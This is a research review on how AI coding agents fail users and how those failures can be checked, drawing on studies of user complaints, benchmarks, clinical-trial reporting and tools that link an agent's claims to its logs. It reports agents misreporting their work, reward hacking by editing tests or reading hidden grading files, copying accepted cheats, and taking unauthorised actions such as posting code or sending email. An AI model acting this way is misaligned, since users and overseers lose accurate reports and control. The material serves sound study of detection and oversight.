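In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, only for problems that developers raised themselves, by correcting the agent or objecting to what it had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent gave an inaccurate account of its own work. The share was higher in terminal sessions (26.66%), where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, than in code editors (20.36%).

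Developers seem to challenge fewer misleading reports than outside readers find. Yang and colleagues started their search from 1,221 of these complaints, apparently all the ones from SWE-chat. Even if each came from a different session, they would cover only 21% of the SWE-chat sessions, compared with the 35% to 37% in the other two studies. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers don't object to many misleading reports, either because they don't notice the problem or because they don't think it's worth a reply.

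Agents rarely volunteered a correction. Only about 9% of all episodes reached a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted.

Tang and colleagues also found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate accounts made up a growing share of the remaining problems. They suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. The evidence for the growing share is fairly weak, because the rise was not statistically significant in editor sessions or terminal sessions taken separately.

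### Users' accounts of dropped plans

Session logs do not record what users expected when they accepted a plan, so the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected are more useful here. The researchers read posts from eight forums about AI agents and built MANDATE, a classification of failures with 23 categories in seven groups. A model then applied it to 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described at least one failure.

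One of the categories, *execution deviation*, covers cases where an agent departs from the expected way of doing a task, including from a plan it proposed and the user accepted. This category accounts for the 11.5% of complaints mentioned earlier (763 of 6,623). The researchers illustrate it with a paraphrased post, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The category also includes agents that skip expected steps or do them out of order, so not all 763 complaints involve an approved plan or a silent change.

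Execution deviation is one of several adherence failures, a group that also includes ignoring explicit instructions. Over the 18 months, this group's share of reported failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65%. Models may have become better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest. But the share would also fall if other failures were reported more often, and reports of agents that keep running without progress or waste resources did increase. The researchers do not give a separate trend for execution deviation.

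Tang and colleagues found the opposite trend in coding sessions from much of the same period. Violations of developers' explicit constraints grew as a share of problems. Both results can be true because one is a share of what people post about and the other is a share of what they object to while working. Neither measures how often an agent departs from an approved plan.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories of failure, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Users rated false accounts of what the agent had done as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are impressions based on short written scenarios, with only 14 to 17 raters per category. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did, which is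 partly to be expected because nobody can report experiencing a failure they missed.

The Reddit posts have a similar gap, because a user who never discovers a substitution has nothing to post about. Silent changes are therefore probably underrepresented. People are also more likely to write about unusual or infuriating failures than routine ones, and the posts are disproportionately about coding. How often each failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many of the 73 users had experienced it. The posts are good evidence that users approve plans and then discover that the agent did something else, but not of how often this happens.

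## Passing tests: what a check of the outcome establishes

A user who can't rely on the approved plan or the work report still has strong reasons to run an acceptance test on what the agent delivered. The company with the three invoices mainly wants correct amounts in euros. If the agent departs from the plan by taking the bank's rates from the published file, the work passes and nobody spends time on a harmless deviation. The work report also doesn't affect the result. An agent that writes "All tests pass" without running the tests gains nothing if the user's own software runs them afterwards.

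According to *DelegateEval* (2026), benchmarks for agents have also shifted from judging the answers a model generates to judging the work it completes. One of its examples, AppWorld, checks the final state of the applications an agent has used, including any changes nobody asked for. *DelegateEval* also recommends deciding in advance how to show that each part of a task is complete.

A pass, however, establishes only that the outcome meets the conditions someone put into the test.

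### Reported complete, then failed by a hidden test

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the results of tests that were mostly hidden from the agents. Each of its 69 software tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, such as writing an interpreter for one version of a programming language and then upgrading it version by version. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left after the previous one. A separate program, the verifier, then grades the step. Each of nine models attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but finished the whole task in only 18.5% of attempts.

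The researchers also classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. Agents reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed, but also in 52% of those that failed. Overall, 65% of steps failed, so 1,000 steps would break down like this:

| | Reported complete, no shortcoming named | Other or no report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step passed | 256 | 94 | 350 |
| Step failed | 338 | 312 | 650 |
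| Total | 594 | 406 | 1,000 |

Of the 594 steps that models reported as complete without reservations, 338 (57%) had failed. The failure rate across all steps was 65%, so a clean report lowers the expected chance of failure by only eight points. Some models' reports are more informative. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave a clean report, the step had failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% across all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

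A failed step may still be mostly right, because a step that misses one check gets no credit. The agents rarely ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. They typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed.

Those tests can miss a great deal. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote web page layout software that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included 2 cases of that kind, and the hidden tests included 22. Tests that an agent writes itself are also weak because they repeat the agent's reading of the specification. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the correct order was in a document in its workspace.

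Agents that passed tended to check their work against something independent. On a task about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an established test program for the protocol and fixed the errors it found. In another task, two agents each upgraded a software library without being asked, and the upgrade changed how the application handled two web requests. One agent compared the new behaviour with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other agent did not do this, and it failed the task. A good test of the outcome therefore caught a harmful deviation without reference to a plan.

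### Requirements missing from the test

Security is easy to leave out of a test, since ordinary users don't try to break a program. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code with a known security risk. Automated screening followed by manual review confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its functional checks but was still vulnerable.

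In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user-supplied text. An attacker could exploit this by adding a second command to the text. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless text, so the program passed. In 52 of the 170 cases, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability.

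All these agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers chose many of the tasks to find particular kinds of failure, so the 170 cases can't provide a failure rate. A newer result suggests that the gap remains. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, running in the OpenCode harness, passed the functional tests on 93.01% of 186 tasks but the security tests on only 28.49%.

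Writing a program to pass tests may make it less secure. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) reports that attacks on web software written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% of the time when it had tests and passed them all. The paper suggests that repairs made to pass the tests can introduce new weaknesses. It also describes three programs by Kimi-2.6 that reassemble messages from fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, but most attacks on them succeeded because the programs never checked for overlapping fragments. The model's notes included the rule about overlaps, but the tests checked only that the programs reassembled valid fragments correctly, not that they rejected bad ones.

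Other requirements are harder to write as tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these ignored the project's coding standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem.

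That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore rates a model at 50% of the human level if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of better work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise. The figure of "roughly half" is probably not accurate for current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which means that models may have seen its solutions in training. The cause of the gap is likely to last longer than the figure, because the tests check how the code behaves, while maintainers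 also care how it is written.

### Passing the test without doing the work

An agent can also exploit a flaw in the test, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This is difficult to measure because a cheat and an honest pass look the same in the results. To separate the two, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests from two coding benchmarks in *ImpossibleBench* so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They instructed agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape the code to pass it, so any pass was a cheat.

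GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one test had a wrong expected answer, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% when one test had a wrong expected answer. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

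Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating:

- **Stricter instructions.** GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on the short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks.
- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
- **Read-only tests.** Agents could no longer edit the tests, but could still write code that recognised them.
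- **A way to stop.** When agents could end the task and flag it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Dip and colleagues found something similar to the last result with faulty data services, where permission to give no answer reduced wrong answers far more than a warning did. An acceptance test is apparently easier to trust when the agent has an acceptable alternative to passing it.

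Newer models still game tests. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time, so no single percentage describes how often agents game tests in general.

In their own experiment, Roth and colleagues put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could find. Software recorded whether the agent opened those files. The table shows results for two of the five models they tested.

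| Extra instruction to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files | Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| A general warning not to exploit weaknesses | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| "Don't read the content of admin/", the folder in question | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The first row may include some innocent exploration, since nothing in the task prompt forbade opening the folder. The second row is closer to normal use, because a user can ask an agent not to cheat but usually doesn't know which shortcuts exist. Even an explicit ban can be interpreted too narrowly. GLM-5.2 ran the files in the forbidden folder and reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

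Another agent, Claude Opus 5, read the grading file, which contained the full reference solution. It reported this and offered to redo the work without the file. The user could then decide whether the shortcut mattered, but the program's test result would have been the same if the agent had not reported it.

### When a test accepts a cheat

If several agents share their work, one accepted cheat can lead to many more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. They could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared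 with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Further experiments changed one part of the record at a time. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents copying the cheat from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Labeling a cheat as rejected therefore reduces copying, but other agents can still learn from it a method that passes the test.

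Simply telling agents the acceptance rule increased cheating. Of 68 agents that worked alone, saw no one else's work, and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. In a comparison group that had an empty record and was not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. A user who tells an agent "I'll accept this if the tests pass" may therefore encourage it to aim at passing the tests.

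Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

### Different methods, same final state

Better tests can catch many of these failures. They cannot enforce every requirement about the method, and the reason is a matter of logic.

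Let *h* be the history of a job, meaning everything the agent did and every reply it received. Let *s(h)* be the state the agent leaves behind. A test *T* of the outcome has access only to that state, so its verdict is *T(s(h))*. Suppose that two histories end in the same state:

s(h₁) = s(h₂), and therefore T(s(h₁)) = T(s(h₂))

If two histories end in the same state and the user's requirement permits only one of them, any test of the final state will give the wrong verdict on one of the two.

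In the original invoice job, the agent used an average exchange rate of 0.90 and got 36,000 euros instead of 36,500, an error of 1.37%. A test that allows a 2% difference, perhaps to avoid failing work over rounding, accepts any total from 35,770 to 37,230 euros, so it would miss this error, while a test with a 1% tolerance would catch it.

Now suppose that each of the three invoices is for 10,000 dollars. At the bank's rates of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, the correct amounts are 9,000, 9,500 and 8,500 euros, for a total of 27,000. The average rate gives 9,000 for each invoice, which also adds up to 27,000. In general, the error in the total is the sum of each invoice multiplied by the difference between the average rate and that day's rate:

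10,000 × (0.90 − 0.90) + 10,000 × (0.90 − 0.95) + 10,000 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0 − 500 + 500 = 0

The approved plan was to write only the total into the file. When the invoices are equal, an agent that follows the plan and an agent that uses the average rate produce identical files, so no test of the file can distinguish them. The user can fix this by asking for each amount as well as the total. The files then differ, and an exact test of the amounts detects the use of the average rate.

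In the third case, the agent takes daily rates from a currency website, and on these three days they happen to match the bank's.

| What the agent did | Total within 2% | Exact total | Each amount exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate; invoices of 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Average rate; three invoices of 10,000 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Another site's matching daily rates; three invoices of 10,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

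In the last row, every number in the file is correct. The change of source is harmless if the company only wants correct numbers, but if its auditors require the bank's own rates, the agent has broken a requirement and no test of those numbers will reveal it. The company may also reuse the method because it passed once, and next month the website's rates may differ from the bank's.

Asking the agent to write the source beside each amount doesn't fully solve the problem, because it could write the bank's name whether or not the amount came from the bank. A reliable check needs evidence from the run itself, such as the recorded tool outputs.

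Zeng and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they required agents to write software themselves. A copy of an existing program behaves correctly in every test, so their verifiers check for code from elsewhere as well as wrong behaviour. In 56 of the 69 tasks, they also gave the agent no access to the public internet while it worked, because the finished program's behaviour could not reveal every violation.

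### Completing a task without permission for every step

A test of the result can miss whether an agent stayed within its authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each task, they wrote criteria for completion and a separate list of actions that the user had not authorised. The software did not block those actions, so the agent had to decide for itself whether to take them.

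In one example, a user asks an agent to find the cause of an error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task, but the user never allowed it to post.

The researchers ran four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs that completed the task. Knowing that an agent completed the task therefore tells us almost nothing about whether it stayed within its authority. The rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%).

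The researchers based the tasks on known failures and put pressure on the agent to overstep, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use. An agent might also take unauthorised actions that were not on the list. The more useful result is that whether an agent completes a task is independent of whether it stays within its authority.

A broader test of the final state would detect some of these violations. A deleted email is missing from the inbox, and a forum post remains on the forum. A test could check for such changes, as AppWorld does, if someone thought to include them. Reading a file is harder to detect this way because it leaves less evidence. One agent, asked to find a target figure in its workspace, searched outside it and opened a private finance file, but this didn't change the contents of any file.

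Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may have kept some agents within bounds, since the simulated user refused any unauthorised action they proposed. But the agents chose when to ask, and the runs in which they were cautious enough to do so may have been safer anyway.

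### Delegation regret

Users also object to unauthorised actions even when they like the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with an agent called OpenClaw. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Most students rated the text as adequate or good, but all 20 said that sending it without confirmation was the riskiest part of the task. The researchers call it *delegation regret* when a user is satisfied with the output but regrets that the agent acted without approval.

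Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest average was for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had rated that task as having the highest stakes. The student could check the agent's answer before submitting the assignment, but could not take back the email.

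One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email to the professor but still expected a final review. Similarly, approving a plan does not mean that a user has accepted every later action. The professor could have received the same email after a review, so a test of the email cannot establish whether the student had a chance to stop it.

Students also objected to smaller undisclosed changes. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had written a file. One complained that it had created the file and "failed to mention" it. The schedule was useful and would have passed a test of its contents.

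The study is small, and its participants were all new to this kind of agent. The researchers asked what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invited criticism. The email was also rated least successful, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of the discomfort may have come from its quality. But the large difference between the email and the other tasks suggests that users care about permission as well as the result, particularly when an action reaches another person and is impossible to undo.

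### How far better tests can go

An obvious reply is that all this argues for better tests. For incomplete and easily gamed tests, that is largely right. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers during development and fixed the weaknesses they found:

| Software under test | Attack | Effect before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process overwrites the grade | The step passes | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
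| Programming tools | A program reads the expected answers from the disk | 62 of 133 cases pass | Only the system administrator's account can read the answers |
| Encryption library | The program stores its answers and reuses them | An apparent 194-fold speedup, against 38-fold for the reference solution | The verifier changes the inputs on every timed call |

Experts also reviewed every task twice. This is far more work than most users can put into a single job. Even for the invoices, an exact test requires finding the three daily rates, which is most of the job. A complete check takes little effort in a few fields, as when software verifies a mathematical proof, but most tasks have no such check.

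A stricter test can also reject good work. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier review of SWE-bench in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. Penalising harmless deviations removes one of the main advantages of judging the outcome. METR found few errors of this kind in the later, human-checked version of the benchmark. Its maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them.

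No improvement of this sort lets a test distinguish between methods that produce the same final state. A test that also uses the action log can check the method, but it is then no longer a test of the outcome alone.

### The cost of human review

People can judge code quality and notice risks that nobody wrote a test for, but their time is limited. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. The researchers measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the project accepts them.

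| | Early in the study | Later in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Because the total also tripled, the number of pull requests without human review rose faster than their share. For every 100 pull requests the company produced at the start, about 11 had no human review. It later produced 310, of which about 99 had none, roughly nine times as many.

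The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. Someone also has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and fewer people were now looking. The company had unlimited AI budgets and an explicit target for output, so other companies may have seen a smaller shift.

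Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such signs, although this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

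People may take longer to review an agent's code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company, but changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

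Companies can give some of this work to AI reviewers, as this one did. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes. The evidence on what AI reviewers catch is mixed. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but each problem had a single known fault. In the confirmed failures Bai and colleagues examined, reviewing agents let vulnerabilities through. In one case, they checked that the program was complete but not that it handled file paths safely. Those agents ran on an old model, so a current one might do better.

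A human reviewer who opens only the finished code or invoice file has the same limitation as a test. They can judge the result more broadly, but they can't distinguish between two methods that leave the same files. To find out which one the agent used, they have to go back to the action log, when they already have twice as many changes to review.

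## Records that tie each deviation to evidence

If each deviation had its own record, a reviewer would not have to search the whole action log for a change of method. Clinical trials have long had a similar rule, under which researchers may change their plans but must say so when they publish.

### Undeclared changes in clinical trials

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers list the outcomes they will measure in patients, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks, in a public register that dates each entry. The primary outcomes, usually one or two, are the main test of the treatment, and the rest are secondary.

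Registration makes it harder to choose the outcomes after seeing the data. Suppose a treatment has no effect and researchers test 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to show an effect is 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. If the paper reported only the outcomes that appeared to show an effect, readers would probably conclude that the treatment works.

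Researchers can have good reasons to change the outcomes a trial measures after it has begun, and the rules allow for this. Under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of journals endorse, they should report any such changes and the reasons for them.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether papers reporting trials declared changes from the trial's plan. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) or, if no protocol from before the trial was public, with the trial's register entry. Changes that the paper declared counted as correct reporting.

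| | Primary outcomes | Secondary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Specified before the trial | 97 | 818 |
| Reported anywhere in the paper | 78 | 451 |
| Missing from the paper | 19 | 367 |

The papers left out 386 planned outcomes, added 365 undisclosed new ones, and moved 5 between the primary and secondary lists. Researchers declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guidelines.

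These figures don't show that the papers reached wrong conclusions. But an earlier review that the team cites found that switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials where researchers had checked for this.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online.

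Some of the editors' replies suggest they misunderstood the rule. Editors at *Annals* objected that the project treated any change of plan as bad science, although it counted declared changes as correct. Two journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, yet the papers had added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes each. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol, which took the team one to seven hours per trial.

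It also took expertise. In one hepatitis C trial, the team noted that the paper had left out a virus test due four weeks after treatment ended. The journal answered that the result was in a table, but the table gave the result for the fourth week of treatment.

Most of the trials contained undeclared changes, even though they had public registers, written guidelines and professional editors. A disclosure rule evidently does little unless someone compares the plan with the report and can act on the difference.

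### The fields of a deviation record

With agents, much of that comparison could take less work because the harness already has the approved plan and the action log. A deviation record would link the two wherever they differ. The table shows an example from the invoice job, in the case where the bank refuses access and the agent takes a monthly average from another website.

| Field | Entry for the invoices | Who can supply it |
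|---|---|---|
| Planned step | Fetch the bank's rate for the date of each invoice | Software copies the text; the agent picks out the step |
| Evidence that it failed | The request to the bank's service, and the reply denying access | Software |
| Substitute | A monthly average of 0.90 from another website, applied to all three invoices | Software records the calls; the agent identifies them as the substitute |
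| Effect on the result | All three amounts are estimates. An error of 0.01 in the rate changes a 10,000-dollar invoice by 100 euros | The agent |
| Who allowed it | Nobody. The plan names no substitute, and the agent did not ask | Software lists the plan and any later approvals |

Without the bank's rates, the agent can't state that the total is 500 euros too low, but it can state how much the total changes with the rate. That is enough for someone in the accounts department to decide whether an estimate will do.

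Software should fill in the last field, because an agent might believe that approval of the plan covered any reasonable way of getting a rate, and write "approved by user". A list of what the user actually approved lets a reader judge whether the approval covered what the agent did.

The record would also help expose an invented rate. The substitute field has to point to a tool reply containing 0.90, and if the agent made the number up, no such reply exists. But the agent could create one by printing 0.90 with its own command and then cite that output, so the check has to trace the number back to a source outside the agent.

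A record like this does not help with the undetected fault, in which the bank's service returns 0.90 three times without an error. In that case, nothing prompts the software or the agent to open a record.

Software can at least make sure that visible failures lead to a record. The review workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* includes an "adjustment review", which checks whether a change to the planned approach needs more validation, disclosure or the user's approval. In one research task, a failure led to a fallback that ran the work serially, which changed how the program set the random seed for each problem. Codex did not disclose the change when it worked without the review, but with the review it told the user and restored the original seeds. This was one of five demonstrations, which show that the method can work but not how often it does.

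The same paper gives a reason to record each deviation when it happens instead of reconstructing it later. In a test called SilentSwap, the researchers planted five changes in each of 100 software tasks. Each change altered a documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed, for example by scoring answers on similarity when the documentation called for an exact match. Eight models searched the code for the changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.428 for locating the changed code and 0.598 for explaining what had changed. Organising the code into linked evidence beforehand raised the first score to 0.570 but left the second unchanged. No model scored above 0.73 on either measure.

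### Linking claims to tool calls

A deviation record starts from the plan, while other systems start from the work report and link its claims to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite several of these systems as ways to make an agent's account checkable.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a "claim-to-evidence graph". Software attached to Codex first records events such as prompts, tool calls and results, and copies the session transcript unchanged. A model then reads these records, groups them into units of work and adds labelled links between them. A "produces" link connects a command to the file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to the test of it, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim. A reader can start at a claim and follow the links back to the recorded calls.

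For the invoices, the total of 36,000 euros would link to the calculation at 0.90, which would link to the website's reply. There would be no link to the bank's rates, because they never arrived.

In one demonstration, an agent had to describe the daily pattern of air pollution in a dataset. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked the error to the repairs, the successful second run and the plot, so a reader could see that the repairs had not affected the data.

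The lower layer of the graph deserves more trust than the links above it because it is a copy of what happened, although the recording software may miss some tools. The links are a model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so their interface keeps the original records one click away. Kim and colleagues present two examples but do not test whether reviewers find more errors with the graph.

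Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead train the model to write the links as it writes its answer. Each sentence comes with the tool call it relies on, the relevant piece of output, and one of three relations: the sentence quotes the output, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A checker then gives each link three marks, each 0 or 1, and multiplies them:

valid = call exists × source is genuine × relation holds

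The invoice report could contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Evidence the agent cites | Call exists | Source genuine | Relation holds | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank's rate was 0.90" | "0.90", from the refused request to the bank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The bank's rate was 0.90" | The website's monthly average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I used a monthly average of 0.90" | The website's monthly average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

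During training, a single invalid link reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero, even if the answer is right. Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions about images. A small model trained to use tools, but without these links in its training examples, answered 70.94% of them correctly. Adding the links raised this to 73.56%, and further training with the reward raised it to 78.23%. The final model also made about 30% fewer tool calls. The answers were only two or three sentences long on average, so it is unclear how well this would work for a report on hours of coding.

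A link also has to preserve what the agent saw. *HANSEL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking the work of web-browsing agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location. The link may open the page without those settings, and the user then has to repeat the search to check the answer. A link to the website's monthly average would be useless if the page showed a different month by the time an auditor opened it, so the record should store the reply itself.

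Links of this kind cover only what the agent chose to write. An agent might write "I used a monthly average of 0.90 and the total is 36,000 euros" and have good evidence for both numbers, but not mention that the bank refused access or that the user had approved a different source. A deviation record therefore has to start from the plan, where the missing step is visible.

### What "all tests pass" must link to

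Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish between claims about actions and claims about results. "I edited the export function" needs a link to the edit, while "All tests pass" needs a link to the action that verified it, because an edit doesn't show that a test passed. Of the claims they extracted from work reports, 32% were about results. Developers most need to check these claims, which are also the hardest to confirm directly from the log.

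The verifying action also has to match the claim. The cases below come from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* and Yang and colleagues' study of unfaithful reports.

| What the evidence must show | A case where it did not |
|---|---|
| The check ran | An agent reported that all tests passed, but had only searched the text of the test files |
| The check reached the real system | Checks of a web service passed by reusing a saved response, without a live request |
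| The full result was clean | An agent kept one line of a code checker's output, "Checked 236 files", and reported "All clean" |
| The result applies to the delivered version | An agent reported a healthy live system, but the health check concerned the previous version |
| The check covered the case in question | Tests of a database change passed, but the code skipped some of the tables it should have changed |

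Software can settle the first and fourth of these fairly easily, by finding a test command in the log and comparing the version it ran on with the version delivered. Judging whether a test covers the case in question is harder. In one of Kim and colleagues' demonstrations, an agent added a function to a software library, tested it, then added protection against missing data and tested that separately. The agent's final message mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which run had covered which behaviour.

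Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. By that standard, "All tests pass" might become "All 40 export tests passed on the final version; I did not test the import function."

### Checking a report automatically

FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' automatic checker, uses GPT-6 Astra. The model receives the report and the records that precede it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the records. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons. The researchers' catalogue of common errors guides the search. For example, the model checks whether a result belongs to the right version.

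The baseline was the same model with the same records and a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of the real cases it catches), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels. FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones.

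The average hides most of the difference, because the majority of claims were faithful and both methods handled those well. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 420 | 60 | 40 |
| Baseline | 290 | 195 | 80 |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the baseline missed. In another report, the agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent before, and the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

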